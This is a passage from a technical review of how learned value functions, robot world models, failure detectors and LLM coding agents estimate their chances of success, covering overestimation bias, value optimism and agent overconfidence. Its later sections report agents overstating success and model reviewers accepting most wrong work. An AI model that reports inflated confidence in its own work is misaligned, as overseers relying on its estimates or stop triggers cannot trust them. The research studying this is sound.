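Bootstrapping can build a small bias into a large one. Suppose that the maximum adds b at every update in the stuck state. The estimate then settles where V = γ(V + b), which gives

$$V = \frac{\gamma\, b}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an upward bias b of only 0.01 per update, V is 0.99, so the critic values a hopeless state as an almost certain success. If there are ten actions, random errors with a standard deviation of 0.0065 are enough to produce that bias. This is a pessimistic case, since it assumes that every update brings fresh errors and that nothing else corrects them.

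Rawat describes evidence that the overestimation bias is substantial in practice. Double DQN, a variant of Q-learning, picks the next action with one network and evaluates it with another, so an error in one is less likely to coincide with an error in the other. In tests on 49 Atari games, Double DQN reduced overestimation by a factor of three to five and raised median performance by 20%.

The bias is harder to remove when the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the maximum may select an action that nobody tried in that state, so no recorded outcome can correct its estimate. This is one reason missing data leads to overestimates more often than underestimates. When the critic wrongly gives an untried action a low value, the maximum excludes it, but a wrongly high value is used in the target.

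### Values that depend on incompatible choices

Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, identified another error in Q-learning, which they named *delusional bias*. This error can occur without random noise. A network of limited size can't represent every possible policy, but Q-learning chooses the best action in each state separately. It can therefore give a state a value that depends on a combination of actions that the network can't represent in a single policy.

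Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. Action 2 moves the agent one state to the right, and in the fourth state it pays 2 and ends the run. Action 1 ends the run with no reward, except in the first state, where it pays 0.3 and has a 10% chance of sending the agent straight to the fourth. Taking action 2 four times would earn 2. But the critic has only two adjustable weights, and one of them, θ₁, sets its values in the two middle states:

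$$Q(s_2, a_2) = 0.8\,\theta_1, \qquad Q(s_3, a_2) = -\theta_1, \qquad Q(s_2, a_1) = Q(s_3, a_1) = 0$$

The agent needs θ₁ to be positive to move right from the second state and negative to move right from the third. An agent that always takes its highest-valued action can therefore never get from the second state to the fourth. It can't collect the reward from the second state, although a different agent could by continuing to move right.

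Q-learning doesn't detect the conflict because each update looks only one step ahead. If training works through the states in batches from last to first, the critic values moving right from the first state at 2, the reward for a walk that the agent can't make. With ordinary training, the conflicting updates counteract each other, and the agent settles on a policy worth 0.3, although the best policy it could represent is worth 0.5.

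Lu and colleagues argue that more data, more computation or a larger network would not remove the bias, because any finite network is unable to represent some combinations of choices. Their hand-built examples show that the bias exists, but not how much of the overestimation in a large network comes from it.

### Lost states that look like winning ones

A critic can only separate states that differ in its input. Suppose a robot's camera can't see inside its gripper. Among all the recorded states with the gripper closed above the shelf, 95% go on to succeed and 5% are lost because the gripper is empty. If the critic outputs v for all of them, its average squared error is

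$$L(v) = 0.95\,(1-v)^2 + 0.05\,v^2$$

which is smallest at v = 0.95. The critic gives the lost states 0.95 too. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole group, and no amount of further training on the same images would lower its output for the empty gripper.

A network can also treat states that differ only subtly almost as if they were identical. Learning to tell the lost states from the others would reduce its average squared error by at most 0.0475, or by about 0.001 if only one state in a thousand were lost. Training therefore does little to teach the network the distinction while larger errors remain elsewhere, which fits Wu's explanation of KataGo's trouble with rings.

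Bootstrapping makes the error worse. Suppose that in half of the recorded steps with this camera view, the gripper holds the cup and the next step succeeds. In the other half the gripper is empty, and the next step shows the same view again until the clock runs out, which the algorithm treats as a truncation. Monte Carlo training would give the view a value of 0.5. Temporal-difference training settles where

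$$v = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \gamma v$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the value estimate v is 0.99. Each time the arm fails to make progress, the update treats the next view as another good chance of success.

*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) derives the exact size of a similar inflation in a simple control problem. The critic fits a quadratic curve to one variable and cannot observe another. The curve could represent the true values perfectly, but bootstrapping gives its quadratic term a coefficient of 16.7, when the correct coefficient is 1.11. When training started from the best available policy, the critic's errors moved the policy away from it.

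Similar inputs can also inflate values even when no information is hidden. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) considers a rewarded step from state s to a similar state s′. Raising the estimate for s also raises the estimate for s′, because the network treats the two states alike. The higher estimate for s′ then raises the target for s. Suppose the step gives a reward of 1 and no further reward follows, so its true value is 1. If the estimate for s′ stays at 90% of the estimate for s, and no data correct it, then with γ = 0.99 the estimate for s rises to about 9.2.

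Learned value functions sometimes do respond to setbacks. Wang, Bowden and colleagues trained them on robot tasks such as picking up an object and folding cloth, and in their examples the estimate worsened when something went wrong and improved when the robot recovered. Some setbacks, such as a dropped object, are easy to see. Their method can also give a state in a timed-out run a good value because it looks like a state in a successful run. This is fair to runs that only needed more time, but a run that could no longer succeed could get the same value if the camera missed the difference.

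### Policies that seek out the critic's errors

SAC and many other algorithms are *actor-critic* methods. The actor is the policy, and it learns by changing its actions in whatever direction raises the critic's output, even if the output is high only because the critic is wrong. Suppose a dose of 0.25 has a true value of 0.8, which the critic estimates correctly, and a dose of 0.10 has a true value of 0.3, which the critic estimates as 0.85. The actor moves to 0.10. A critic that is accurate on average can therefore be badly wrong in the states that the agent visits. An actor can reach overrated states through ordinary training, without the deliberate search used by the adversary that beat KataGo.

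Visiting an overrated state should also help correct its value estimate, since the agent then observes what happens there. If the critic learns too slowly, though, the policy can lose its skill before the critic corrects the estimate.

*Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (Dimitrov and Spigler, 2026) describes a policy that lost its skill almost at once. The agent chose a daily drug dose between 0 and 1 for a simulated tumour with drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells. A cure required 200 consecutive days with the tumour below 5% of its maximum size and resistant cells in the minority. The researchers used optimal control theory to build a reference treatment with three phases. It gives no drug while the resistant cells decline, then gives the full dose as far as toxicity allows, and then holds the dose at 0.25.

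A neural network that copied this treatment cured the tumour in all 30 test runs. The researchers then used it as the actor and trained it further with SAC. Within 1,000 training steps, the cure rate fell from 100% to 0%. The same happened for all five settings of SAC's entropy term, which controls how strongly randomness is rewarded, with three runs of each. It also happened with another actor-critic algorithm, TD3, and when the researchers penalised the actor for departing from the original treatment. The new policy gave a low dose from the first day and kept the tumour stable for the full 700 days without curing it.

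To test whether the critic was responsible, Dimitrov and Spigler took it from one collapsed agent and followed the reference treatment to a cure. At each state, they compared the critic's values for the reference dose and the collapsed policy's dose. The critic gave the collapsed policy's dose the higher value in 96% of states, and in an average of 94.8% across ten other starting conditions. The gap was largest in the final phase, where a cure depends on holding the right dose.

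This is good evidence that the critic was steering the actor away from the cure by the end, but it doesn't show that the critic's values were wrong. An action value is the expected return from taking one action and then following the current policy. If that policy never cures anyone, a single correct dose may make little difference, so the critic's ranking could be accurate for the collapsed agent. The researchers could have settled this by continuing the simulation from each state after each dose, but they compared the critic's outputs only with each other. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from a single tumour model and that it is consistent with the critic causing the collapse but doesn't prove it.

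### A critic that undervalued carrying on

Critics can also err in the other direction. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained agents to bid in a series of five auctions for advertising space against an opponent that always bid 5. The agent paid for each win immediately but received the value of the advertising only after the last auction. The best policy was to bid slightly more than 5 every time, for a total profit of almost 25. Several actor-critic agents improved for a while, then began bidding too low to win and earned almost nothing.

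The researchers examined one critic shortly before such a collapse. The agent had two auctions left and had already won one advertising slot, worth 10 at the end. They estimated the true values by sampling 50,000 final bids from the agent's policy.

| | True value | Critic's value |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the run after losing the current auction | about 10.0 | about 0.00085 |
| Bidding just below 5 now | about 10 | about 0 |
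| Bidding just above 5 now | about 15 | about −5 |

The critic's estimates barely reflected the payment at the end. Winning another slot appeared to cost 5 and return nothing, so the critic ranked a losing bid above a winning one. An actor that follows such a critic learns to stop bidding to win, and once it rarely wins, it collects little data that could correct the critic's error.

Unlike the tumour study, this test compared the critic's estimate with what the same policy would have earned. But it covers only one state in one training run, and the researchers chose that state because a collapse was near. A stop trigger that relied on this critic would have halted the agent when it could still earn a profit of about 10. Lowering every estimate to guard against overconfidence would have made that mistake more likely.

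## Do robots' value predictions tell failed actions from successful ones?

Many robots learn from demonstrations of tasks done correctly, so their critics are trained on few failures and may overrate failed states. One test compares the values a critic predicts for two actions from the same starting point, one that succeeds and one that fails.

### How a world model predicts success

A robot *world model* is a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after a proposed action. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes a model that also chooses the actions and predicts a value. Its developers, at NVIDIA and Stanford, built it by fine-tuning a model that generates short videos on robot demonstrations. It takes in the current camera images, the robot's position and an instruction, and generates a short sequence of actions, the predicted camera images at the end of that sequence, and a value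 for the state those images show. Because a video model can only generate frames, the developers represent the value as an extra frame filled with copies of one number.

The training label for the value is the discounted outcome of the recorded run:

$$V_{\text{label}}(s_t) = \gamma^{\,H-t}\, R$$

Here R is the final score, between 0 and 1, and H is the last step. This is Monte Carlo training, so bootstrapping can't inflate the values.

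A robot can carry out the model's actions and ignore its other outputs. It can also plan by generating several actions, predicting the result of each and choosing the one with the highest value. Planning helps only if good actions get higher values than bad ones. The developers found that demonstrations alone covered too narrow a range for this, so they first fine-tuned the model on the robot's own attempts. Planning then raised task completion by an average of 12.5 percent on two difficult real-robot tasks.

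### Perturbed demonstrations

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested the released Cosmos Policy model on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. They took successful demonstrations and altered the actions partway through, leaving the earlier actions unchanged. They used six kinds of alteration, such as gripping too weakly, letting go too early and tilting the wrist, each at five levels of severity.

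An altered action doesn't always fail, so the researchers ran every altered sequence in the simulator. In LIBERO-Goal, one part of the benchmark, 56 demonstrations produced 1,680 altered runs, of which 484 failed and 1,196 succeeded. For each failed run, they gave the model the camera view from just before the actions diverged and compared its values for the original and altered actions, keeping the instruction and random seed the same.

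The model's average predicted value was 0.603 for the original actions and 0.601 for the failing ones. It gave 79% of the failing sequences a value above 0.5, a rate that Xu and colleagues call *value optimism*. Its predictions separated failed from successful altered runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.497). The same model still completed 98.4% of LIBERO-Goal tasks, which is possible because a robot needs only the model's actions, not its value predictions, to complete a task.

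The 79% may overstate how often the model's predictions are optimistic for unfamiliar runs. Most of the failing sequences were altered versions of demonstrations the model had trained on as successes. Only 53 came from demonstrations outside the official training data, and the predictions were optimistic for 26% of those. But these 53 came from just three demonstrations, so the lower rate could reflect the particular tasks or types of failure.

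### Why a model can ignore the action

Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why ordinary training data may not teach a model to compare actions. Suppose that each situation x appears in the data with only one action, π(x). For any predictor f(x, a), one can define another that ignores the action:

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

The two predictors give identical outputs on the training data, so training has no reason to prefer the one that uses the action.

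Now suppose that the same situation appears twice, once with an action that succeeds and once with an action that fails. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success, p. Its total logistic loss on the pair is

$$-\log p - \log(1-p) \ \ge\ 2\log 2 \approx 1.39$$

A predictor that uses the action can bring this loss close to zero. The proof assumes a simpler training objective than the real model's, and it doesn't show that Cosmos Policy fails for this reason. It does suggest that training on pairs of this kind could fix the problem.

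### The repair and its price

The repair, called CureWM, fine-tunes the released model on its 2,000 official training records plus 822 altered runs, of which 242 failed and 580 succeeded. The failures get a value label of zero, and the network and training objective stay the same. All 822 runs came from LIBERO-Goal, and the researchers made them from different demonstrations than those altered for the test. The table compares the released and repaired models on all four parts of LIBERO. A false alarm is a successful altered run with a value of 0.5 or less.

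| | Value optimism | AUROC | False alarms | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, released | 79.1% | 0.497 | 30.5% | 98.4% |
| Goal, repaired | 30.2% | 0.743 | 38.0% | 94.8% |
| Spatial, released | 65.7% | 0.518 | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| Spatial, repaired | 47.7% | 0.629 | 35.0% | 96.2% |
| Object, released | 54.5% | 0.464 | 57.4% | 99.8% |
| Object, repaired | 37.4% | 0.587 | 59.4% | 99.8% |
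| LIBERO-10, released | 2.5% | 0.479 | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| LIBERO-10, repaired | 2.5% | 0.493 | 99.4% | 95.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the repaired model separated failures from successes much better but raised more false alarms. Extra training on the official data alone left the AUROC at 0.495, so the improvement came from the altered runs. That extra training also lowered task completion to 96.4%, which accounts for part of the fall to 94.8%. The 30% optimism was the best result from four repaired models, and the other three ranged from 38% to 43%.

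The gains depended on the type of failure. For weak grips, the AUROC rose from 0.45 with official data alone to 0.86 after the repair. For shaking on contact, it stayed at about 0.5. For tilted wrists, it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the repaired model raised false alarms on 68% of the tilted-wrist runs that succeeded. The model usually improved on early releases even when the repair data left them out, but it often got worse on tilted wrists when those were left out.

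The researchers also tried the repair on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks. They read the value three quarters of the way through each run, when many mistakes would already have happened. For opening and closing drawers and doors, the AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.839. After the repair, the model opened a drawer in 25 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and closed a double door in 26 of 30, down from all 30.

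### Low values are not the same as detection

The released model's optimism on LIBERO-10 was only 2.5%, but the model also gave low values to nearly every successful run. An alarm set at 0.5 would catch 97.5% of the failures and interrupt 99.7% of the successful runs.

The discount factor probably explains part of this. Training used γ = 0.99, and if that applies at every control step, the correct value is below 0.5 whenever success is at least 69 steps away. LIBERO-10 tasks are long, and *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful runs with two other robot policies averaged 253 steps, which would make the correct value at the start about 0.08. A lower threshold would therefore reduce the false alarms, but it would not make the alarm much more useful, because the AUROC was near chance.

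Training can produce the same kind of pessimism. In one test, Xu and colleagues labelled all 822 altered runs as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. Optimism about the failures in the training data fell to 10%, compared with 17% for the properly repaired model, but the average value for successful actions also fell, to 0.147. On the held-out runs, the average gap in value between successful and failing actions was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the properly repaired model.

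### Fresh failures taught the model less

Altering demonstrations takes more work than recording the robot's own failures. To compare the two, Xu and colleagues ran the released policy for 8,000 episodes and collected 238 failures. They trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations. They matched the two models on failures per task, successful runs and training steps (7,500), and tested both on the same 484 altered failures as before.

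| Training data | Value of failing actions | Value of successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With fresh failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Fresh failures lowered the values of good and bad actions almost equally, while altered demonstrations mainly lowered the values of bad ones. This fits the argument about pairs, since a fresh failure rarely has a matching success that is identical until some later step. Of the 140 fresh failures, 69 had a recorded success from the same starting state, but the actions in all 69 pairs differed at the first step.

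However, the comparison favours altered demonstrations because the test failures came from the same six kinds of alteration. A test on fresh failures could have given a different result. The two sets of training failures also differed in type and timing, so the shared early actions may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

### Tests on a physical arm

Xu and colleagues also repaired Ctrl-World, a world model that predicts video but no value, for use with a Franka robot arm. The arm had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. The researchers ran each action sequence on the arm and recorded the outcome. They counted a prediction as optimistic if its final images were closer, by a measure of image similarity, to the recorded success than to the recorded failure.

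In two evaluations with 15 failing sequences each, a model trained only on successes made optimistic predictions for 27 of the 30 failures, and the repaired model did so for 10. The AUROC for detecting failure from the distance to the successful outcome rose from 0.67 to 0.90. Measuring that distance requires a recording of how the same attempt should end, so a robot couldn't use it to detect failure on a new task.

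Three people who had not worked on the project watched predicted videos from the first evaluation without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they saw success in 8 of the 15 failing sequences for the unrepaired model and in none for the repaired model. The counts from the similarity measure were 13 and 6. The raters confirmed the improvement but saw fewer false successes than the measure had indicated. The repair on the cup task gave no benefit when the arm had to pick up a cube instead.

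### Predicted videos that show success

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, introduced the six kinds of altered action that CureWM uses. Their benchmark covers 12 configurations of world models, most of which predict only video. It defines *optimism bias* as the probability that the predicted video shows success when the action should fail:

$$\text{OB} = P(\text{predicted success} \mid \text{actual failure})$$

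The benchmark reports 1 − OB as a percentage, so a higher score is better. Vision-language models judge the videos, and they agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time on a held-out sample.

Scores for predicting failures ranged from 12.8 to 87.2. The smaller version of a world model called DreamDojo scored 48.7. After further training on mostly successful attempts by a humanoid robot, its rate of completing normal tasks in video rose from 14% to 92%, but its failure-prediction score fell to 23.1. The larger version scored 12.8 both before and after this training. Training that makes a world model better at showing successful tasks can therefore make it worse at showing failures.

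Some predictions that MiraBench counts as optimistic may have been correct, because Yang and colleagues assumed that the altered actions would fail and did not run them. In CureWM's simulations, only 47% of LIBERO-Goal runs failed at the highest severity. That figure doesn't carry over directly to MiraBench, because the robots and tasks were different.

### Values that fall after a mistake

In CureWM's test on LIBERO, a model has to predict a failure from a camera view that comes from before the mistake. A value function that can't do this may still respond once the mistake is visible. *FAR*, the method for robots that retry after failing, relies on that response.

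FAR trains its critic to base its values mainly on actions that appear in the data, which limits overestimation. After a failed attempt, it calculates how much the value changed over each short sequence of H actions:

$$\Delta V_t = V(s_{t+H}) - V(s_t)$$

The method treats the sequences with the lowest changes as the likely causes of the failure. It then adjusts the policy to make those sequences less likely, and the robot tries again from wherever the objects ended up. In one attempt to pick up a can, the method singled out the moment when the gripper pushed the can away, and the robot succeeded on its second try.

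FAR uses changes in value, so a critic that overestimates every value by the same amount would give the same result as one without that error. Across six test settings, the robot succeeded 74.9% of the time when FAR attributed the failure to the sequences with the lowest changes, and 72.0% when it attributed the failure to the whole attempt. Retrying without any learning gave 68.3%. The advantage of locating the mistake was small, and the results varied by about two points between training runs.

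FAR also has an easier task than an alarm. It is applied to an attempt already known to have failed, and it can compare every part of that attempt. Even a successful run has a sequence with the lowest change in value, so an alarm has to determine, during the run, whether a fall is large enough to matter.

### How early do failure detectors respond?

Researchers can train a separate detector on a robot policy's successes and failures instead of relying on a value function. Many of these detectors monitor *vision-language-action models*, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *SAFE* (2025) feeds the policy's internal activations into a small network that outputs a failure score at each step. Its best version averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on simulated tasks it had not been trained on. On a real robot, SAFE raised alarms after the policy froze in one run and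 after an object slipped from the gripper in another.

Detectors can also work on much longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues built one that uses a world model's predictions and tested it on simulated household tasks that averaged 8,557 steps. It reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the best earlier method. But both this figure and *SAFE*'s use each run's highest failure score, so a score that rises only on the last step counts as much as one that rises early.

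*SAFE* also reports the average time of the first alarm, as a fraction of the run, and compares it with failure times marked by people. It could raise alarms early in a run, possibly before the failure. However, an average can hide poor timing, because one alarm 100 steps early and another 100 steps late average out to exactly on time.

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) shows one run in which SAFE's alarm came too early and another in which it came too late. They attribute both errors to SAFE's training, which labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. They went through runs frame by frame to mark where the robot first clearly went off course, and trained their own detector on a small share of these labels. For the policy π₀ on new tasks, their detector's AUROC for classifying individual steps was 0.905, compared with 0.766 for SAFE.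 For OpenVLA, their detector was no better than SAFE.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, checked the timing of alarms in each run separately. They counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came at or before the failure time, which an AI model marked from the video. Their score averages this detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that raised alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20. The table compares their detector, VLA-TuG, with a version of SAFE.

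| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, familiar tasks | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| LIBERO-10, new tasks | 47.9 | 34.9 |
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 47.6 | 44.5 |
| Real robot, new tasks | 25.8 | 25.1 |

On new tasks with a real robot, both detectors were barely better than random alarms, although the small number of real runs makes these scores imprecise. VLA-TuG did better on new simulated tasks, perhaps because it trains on failed runs only up to the time of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that training on later steps helps a detector recognize a run that has already failed, but not predict failure.

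These failure times mark when a mistake becomes visible or when a person would take over, not when the task becomes impossible to complete. Ma and colleagues found that some robots went off course, recovered and completed the task. A task can also become impossible before anything looks wrong, as in the matplotlib run. If a gripper misses a cup and the alarm goes off at that moment, VLA-TuG's test counts the alarm as on time, whether or not the robot could still try again.

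## How well do language-model agents judge their chances as they work?

Researchers can interrupt a language-model agent as it works and ask for its chance of success as a percentage, whereas a robot's failure detector has to be trained separately. Most studies that do this use coding agents that try to fix real bugs in open-source projects. Hidden tests determine whether each fix works, so researchers can compare every stated chance with an outcome.

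### Asking the agent after every step

Barkan and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a Python script. After every call, the researchers told the agent how many calls it had used and asked it to estimate its chance of fixing the bug with the rest. They asked one more question when the agent submitted its fix. The researchers told each agent that it was being judged on the accuracy of its estimates rather than on its fixes.

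All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model's average estimate rose further above its success rate as it worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as an agent learned more about its task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident.

An agent that is making progress might seem entitled to more confidence, but the average over all tasks should not move. If V(h_t) is the true chance of success given the history up to step t, then

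$$\mathbb{E}[V(h_t)] = \mathbb{E}\big[P(Y=1 \mid h_t)\big] = P(Y=1)$$

at every step. An agent that fixes 40% of its bugs should average 40% at the start, in the middle and at the end. Good estimates move apart during the work, up in the runs that will succeed and down in the others. A rising average means that the estimates are going up in some runs without going down enough in the rest.

The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks successes above failures, therefore climbed early in the work and later fell below its starting level. The true value of a failed run ends at zero, so confidence in these runs rose while their true value fell.

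Most of the OpenAI models did better, with an AUROC that increased as they worked. But only four of the ten models ranked their attempts significantly better after submitting than after the first tool call. Several Sonnet models recovered some of their lost accuracy when they looked back at the finished fix. Models that reason at length before acting were no better than the others at predicting success or updating their predictions.

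Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on the chances of success they state. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each for a short Python task, which the models could accept or decline. A correct answer earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Half of the tasks were too hard for the models. In nearly every case, a model accepted when its stated chance of success was above some cut-off and declined when it was below.

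The models also saw the result of each contract they accepted. After repeated failures, all of them still predicted success more than half the time, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more selective about which estimates to act on, though its ranking of the tasks had not improved. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and roughly broke even.

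### Asking another copy of the model

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about 100 lines in four files. A separate instance of the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it was given the bug report and the code. During the work, it was given the agent's steps up to 25%, 50% or 75% of the run. Afterwards, it was given the finished patch, already applied to the code.

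This assessor could read and search files but could not change them or run anything, because the researchers didn't want it to see test results. The study therefore measures how well a model judges work by reading it. An agent that can run its own tests might catch some of the failures the assessor missed, and it also knows what it tried and why. But the agents in the study by Barkan and colleagues could run code and were still overconfident, so the inability to run tests can't explain all of the overconfidence.

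After the work, the Gemini assessor predicted success 77% of the time, but the agent had succeeded on 22% of the tasks. The GPT assessor predicted success 73% of the time, compared with an actual success rate of 35%, and the Claude assessor 61% of the time, compared with 27%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts gave a chance below 30%.

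In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct, so polling several models would not have helped.

### Doubt that fell on good and bad work alike

Confidence fell during the work in 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs, an effect that Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". This decline looks less promising as a warning of failure when the successful and failed runs are examined separately.

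| Model (success rate) | Average estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% of the run | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

The average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in the runs that succeeded, compared with 38 in those that failed. Three quarters of the way through, its average estimate was below its actual success rate, so it had gone from overconfident to underconfident without getting any better at identifying failures. A stop trigger set at 50% would have gone off in many runs, both successful and failed.

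Gemini is a partial exception because its AUROC rose to 0.64, but with only 22 successful runs, that estimate is very uncertain. Similar AUROCs in the study had 95% confidence intervals about 0.25 wide.

Claude models' confidence thus rose in one study and fell in the other. The studies used different models and benchmarks, and they collected the estimates differently. In the first, the agent gave estimates partway through its own work and may have avoided contradicting its earlier answers. In the second, a model new to the task read an unfinished attempt, with a prompt that asked it to look for signs of confusion. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered.

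### Why a finished patch can reassure

All three models ranked the tasks by their chance of success slightly better before the work than after it, even though a finished patch gives the assessor more information than the bug report alone. None of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a patch may shift the assessor from considering what makes the task hard to checking whether the patch looks sensible, which a wrong patch from a capable model usually does.

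One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the agent started, the assessor gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was that the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting in another program. After reading the patch, the assessor noted that its logic seemed sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

The researchers then told the assessor to search for bugs before giving an estimate, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct. They compared the two approaches on a task from the OpenLibrary project, where the patch also failed. With the original question, the assessor saw a plausible one-line addition and gave 85%. When told to search for bugs, it followed the new field through the code, found that a later function would drop it, and gave 25%.

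| Model | Overconfidence before, after, after a bug search (points) | AUROC before, after, after a bug search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35, 39, 26 | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77, 55, 40 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34, 20 | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |

The bug search reduced overconfidence in all three models, at roughly twice the cost per review. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good patches (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points), so the model had become more pessimistic about both. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for good patches and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Claude and Gemini may have found some of the bugs, but with 100 tasks the difference between good and bad patches was not statistically significant for either model.

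A uniform change like GPT's needs no new prompt. *Platt scaling*, a standard method, fits a curve to past estimates and outcomes and uses it to convert each new estimate x:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ax+b)}}$$

Applying this to GPT's ordinary reviews cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But the AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, and g preserves that order if a is positive, so GPT's AUROC stays at 0.58. When the original estimates hardly separate good patches from bad ones, the fitted curve is nearly flat. Almost every patch then gets an estimate close to the overall success rate of 35%, which is little help in deciding which patch to reject.

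### Models of late 2026

Coding agents have improved since these experiments. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 now fixes 89% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and GPT-6 Astra fixes 84%. Overconfidence on that benchmark has to shrink, because an agent that fixes 89% of the bugs can overestimate its success rate by at most 11 percentage points. But the agents may be no better at recognizing which bugs they failed to fix.

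Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with the newest models, but two studies from November 2026 tested related abilities. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models as reviewers that had to accept or reject work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong work and Claude Fable 5 accepted 93%, though both rejected very little correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong work, but it also rejected 58% of the correct work.

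A simple way to compare a lenient reviewer with a strict one is to subtract the share of correct work each rejects from the share of wrong work it rejects. Flipping a coin scores 0 and a perfect reviewer scores 1. Opus 5.5 had the best score of the ten, at 0.15. Fable 5 scored 0.05 and GPT-6 Astra 0.01. The stricter model had in effect lowered its threshold for rejecting work without getting better at telling which work was wrong.

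The other study is more encouraging. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for its chances of settling each of 100 open conjectures in mathematics and then compared the estimates with the results. The estimates were much too high, but the model did succeed more often on the conjectures where its estimates were higher. The study tested only whether the model could rank problems by difficulty, not whether it could notice that an attempt had gone wrong.

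### When does confidence start to predict the outcome?

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked stated confidence through much longer searches. Five models with between 27 billion and a trillion parameters answered difficult questions by searching the web, with up to 80 tool calls each, and gave a confidence score at every step. After the last step, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was about 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at the 90% point. Average confidence at the halfway point was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

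The main prompt was about the usefulness of the current step rather than the final answer, which alone could make early scores less predictive. But two other ways of asking gave the same pattern.

Li, Yu and colleagues think the main reason is that agents keep changing direction. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, agents explicitly changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over its first four searches. It then combined the clues in a new way and found the right man on the next step, and its confidence rose to 85%. A rule that stopped runs when confidence fell below 60% would have ended this one a step before the agent found the answer.

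The same models' confidence was more informative in command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects and the agents changed direction less. Halfway through those tasks, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. This fits the explanation, though the two kinds of task differ in other ways.

A low AUROC halfway through a run may mean that the agent hasn't noticed it has lost, or that the outcome is still open. If every run has the same true chance of success at that point, even a perfect estimate can't rank the eventual successes above the failures. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the true chance of success at the midpoint, not just the final outcomes.

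### Measuring true value by restarting the agent

Shen and colleagues measured an agent's chances partway through a task by running it repeatedly from the middle of its own failed attempts. The agent was the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B with a limit of 100 steps. It first attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each. It solved 77 of the tasks every time and never solved 28, so those were not useful for this measurement. The researchers took failed runs from the 21 tasks that it solved between two and six times, where a failure meant that something had gone wrong along the way.

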